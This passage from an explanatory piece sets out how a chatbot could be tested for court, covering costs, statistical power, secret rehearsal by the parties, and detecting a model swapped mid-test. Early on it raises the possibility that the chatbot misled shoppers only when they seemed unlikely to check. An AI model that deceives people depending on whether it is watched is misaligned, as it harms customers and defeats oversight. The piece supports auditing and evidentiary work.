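The customers can fairly argue that half of real shoppers asked vague questions, and that the sales instruction nearly tripled the errors those shoppers met. The retailer can fairly argue that the test shows no harm from commission to shoppers who asked precise questions. The evidence on culpability is ambiguous because the results fit two explanations. A vague question may leave more room for the sales instruction to shape the answer, which looks like a design fault that a small pilot would have caught. Or the chatbot may have misled people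 only when they seemed unlikely to check. In the hypothetical verdict, the judge finds negligence but limits the finding about commission to customers whose saved conversations contain vague questions.

### Where the money goes

The hours below are assumptions, but the rates come from surveys. SEAK, a company that trains expert witnesses, surveyed more than 1,600 of them in 2024 and found median hourly fees of $450 for preparation, $475 for depositions and $500 for trial. The budget allows $300 an hour for the engineer who copies and freezes the chatbot. In a 2025 survey by IEEE-USA, an association of engineers, roughly one in five technical consultants charged that much or more.

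| Item (hypothetical) | Hours | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester: plan, scenarios and scoring key | 80 | $450 | $36,000 |
| Tester: set-up, run and checks on the scoring | 40 | $450 | $18,000 |
| Tester: preliminary and final reports | 25 | $450 | $11,250 |
| Tester: deposition | 7 | $475 | $3,325 |
| Tester: trial | 8 | $500 | $4,000 |
| Engineer: frozen copy | 20 | $300 | $6,000 |
| Two party experts: preparation | 100 | $450 | $45,000 |
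| Two party experts: trial | 16 | $500 | $8,000 |
| Model access | – | – | $1,500 |
| **Total** | **296** | | **$133,075** |

Model access makes up about 1% of the total cost. An older edition of Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average support conversation at about 3,700 tokens, so the main run's 4,080 conversations would use about 15 million. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens the model reads and $20 per million it writes. Even if every token were billed at the higher rate, the main run would cost about $300. Newer Claude models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, which raises the cost to about $390. The remaining $1,100 for model access covers pilots, checks before and after the run, and a second model to score the replies. Long refund documents in the prompt would add to the bill, but it would still be small.

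The tester's share is $72,575, more than the rough estimate of $60,000 in the discussion of Rule 706, because it includes testimony and a higher hourly rate. The table leaves out lawyers, who would probably cost more than everyone in it. For comparison, ProMarket's *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry* (2026) reports that the two sides' economists together routinely cost seven figures in major commercial cases.

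### A version for a small claim

One misled shopper may not need a test. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page of the website said they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt had no lawyer, sent in a screenshot, and won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812 with interest and fees. The tribunal decided the case in writing. It considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care, but not how often the chatbot made the mistake or why.

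A test becomes useful when a small group of customers wants to prove that commission was the cause. The cheaper version of the test has one expert for both sides, no sealed scenarios and no depositions. Each side writes 30 questions, and the expert puts all 60 to the chatbot five times in each of the two conditions. The 600 conversations cost less than $50, and ten hours of the expert's time cost $4,500.

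This version is much less sensitive. Even with matching, misstatements would have to rise from 4% to about 12% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A null result would therefore be only weak evidence against the smaller rise that the full test is designed to detect. The expert also needs a different kind of interval, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard method is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. In its simulations, a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly performed better.

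If even $4,500 is too much, the tribunal could ask the retailer for its own records. In *Moffatt*, the airline offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, although it was best placed to know. The tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A retailer that refused to produce its sales comparisons could face the same inference.

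### If one side rehearses in secret

Suppose that rise under one wording is real, and the customers' lawyer already knows about it. Before the lawyer filed the complaint, a consultant spent a month questioning the live chatbot through ordinary shopper accounts and found that the errors clustered in its answers to vague questions about commission products. The lawyer now proposes that 80% of the scenarios be vague. The customers' testifying expert knows nothing about the consultant and files a pilot history that is honest but omits the consultant's tests.

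The court would not notice the rehearsal, because the protocol does not cover consultants who never testify and every document on the docket is true. The retailer might find a group of accounts in its logs that asked only about refunds, but it could not easily prove whose they were.

The court would notice that the lawyer's figure of 80% for vague questions is too high, because the reviewer found that only half of real shoppers asked vaguely. The lawyer's mix would have raised the average effect from 4.5 points to 6.9. If the retailer had not kept its logs, the judge would have had little basis for rejecting that mix.

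The retailer can rehearse more thoroughly than the customers because it can question its own copy of the chatbot without leaving a trace outside the company. Sealing the scenarios hides their exact content, but the retailer can still learn which kinds of conversation to avoid. If it discovers that most false promises come late in long conversations, it can say nothing when the parties agree to test single questions, and the court will not notice that long conversations are missing unless the customers point it out.

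### If the model changes

Suppose the developer breaks the protocol by replacing the model halfway through the run, while everyone else follows it. The new version gives the same refund answers with or without the commission instruction, so the true error rate in the commission condition drops from 8% to 4% for the remaining conversations and averages 6% over the whole run. The measured difference shrinks to about two percentage points, and the chance of detecting it falls from 80% to about a third. The judge would probably receive a report that the test detected no rise in errors.

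Whether anyone notices the change depends on the order of the runs. If the tester finishes all the commission conversations before starting the others, the change could look like ordinary variation between scenarios. If the tester instead goes through all 408 scenarios ten times, finishing each pass before starting the next, errors in the commission condition would fall from 8% in the first five passes to 4% in the last five. Because the questions are the same in every pass, that drop would probably stand out in the log. The plan should therefore fix the order as well as the number of runs.

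A replacement before the run is harder to catch because no break appears in the log, so the tester has to compare the new answers with answers saved when the retailer froze the chatbot. Such changes are not rare. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) cites 2022 work by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues that found significant shifts in a third of the machine learning services they tested. That was before language models were in wide commercial use.

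A provider might also send only some requests to a different model to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that can detect this. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each reply is. The auditor then adjusts for any general shift, which an honest provider's settings could cause, and counts the replies that are still very unlikely. The audit takes a few minutes of computing and costs less than $0.16 in access charges. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the audit detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time.

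In one of the three remaining settings, which is close to the retailer's case, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform to users with ordinary settings. The audit never detected a 10% substitution rate, even with 400 requests, and it detected a 25% rate only 7% of the time with 200 requests. The audit also requires the model's weights, which the developers of many commercial models do not release. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) mentions a hardware alternative, in which a protected part of the processor certifies which model is running, but the developer would have to install it before the dispute.

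If the tester finds a change, the judge can set aside the affected passes. The first five passes alone would still have about a 75% chance of detecting the rise from 4% to 8%, because they cover all 408 scenarios. Repeating the other five would require the old version of the model.
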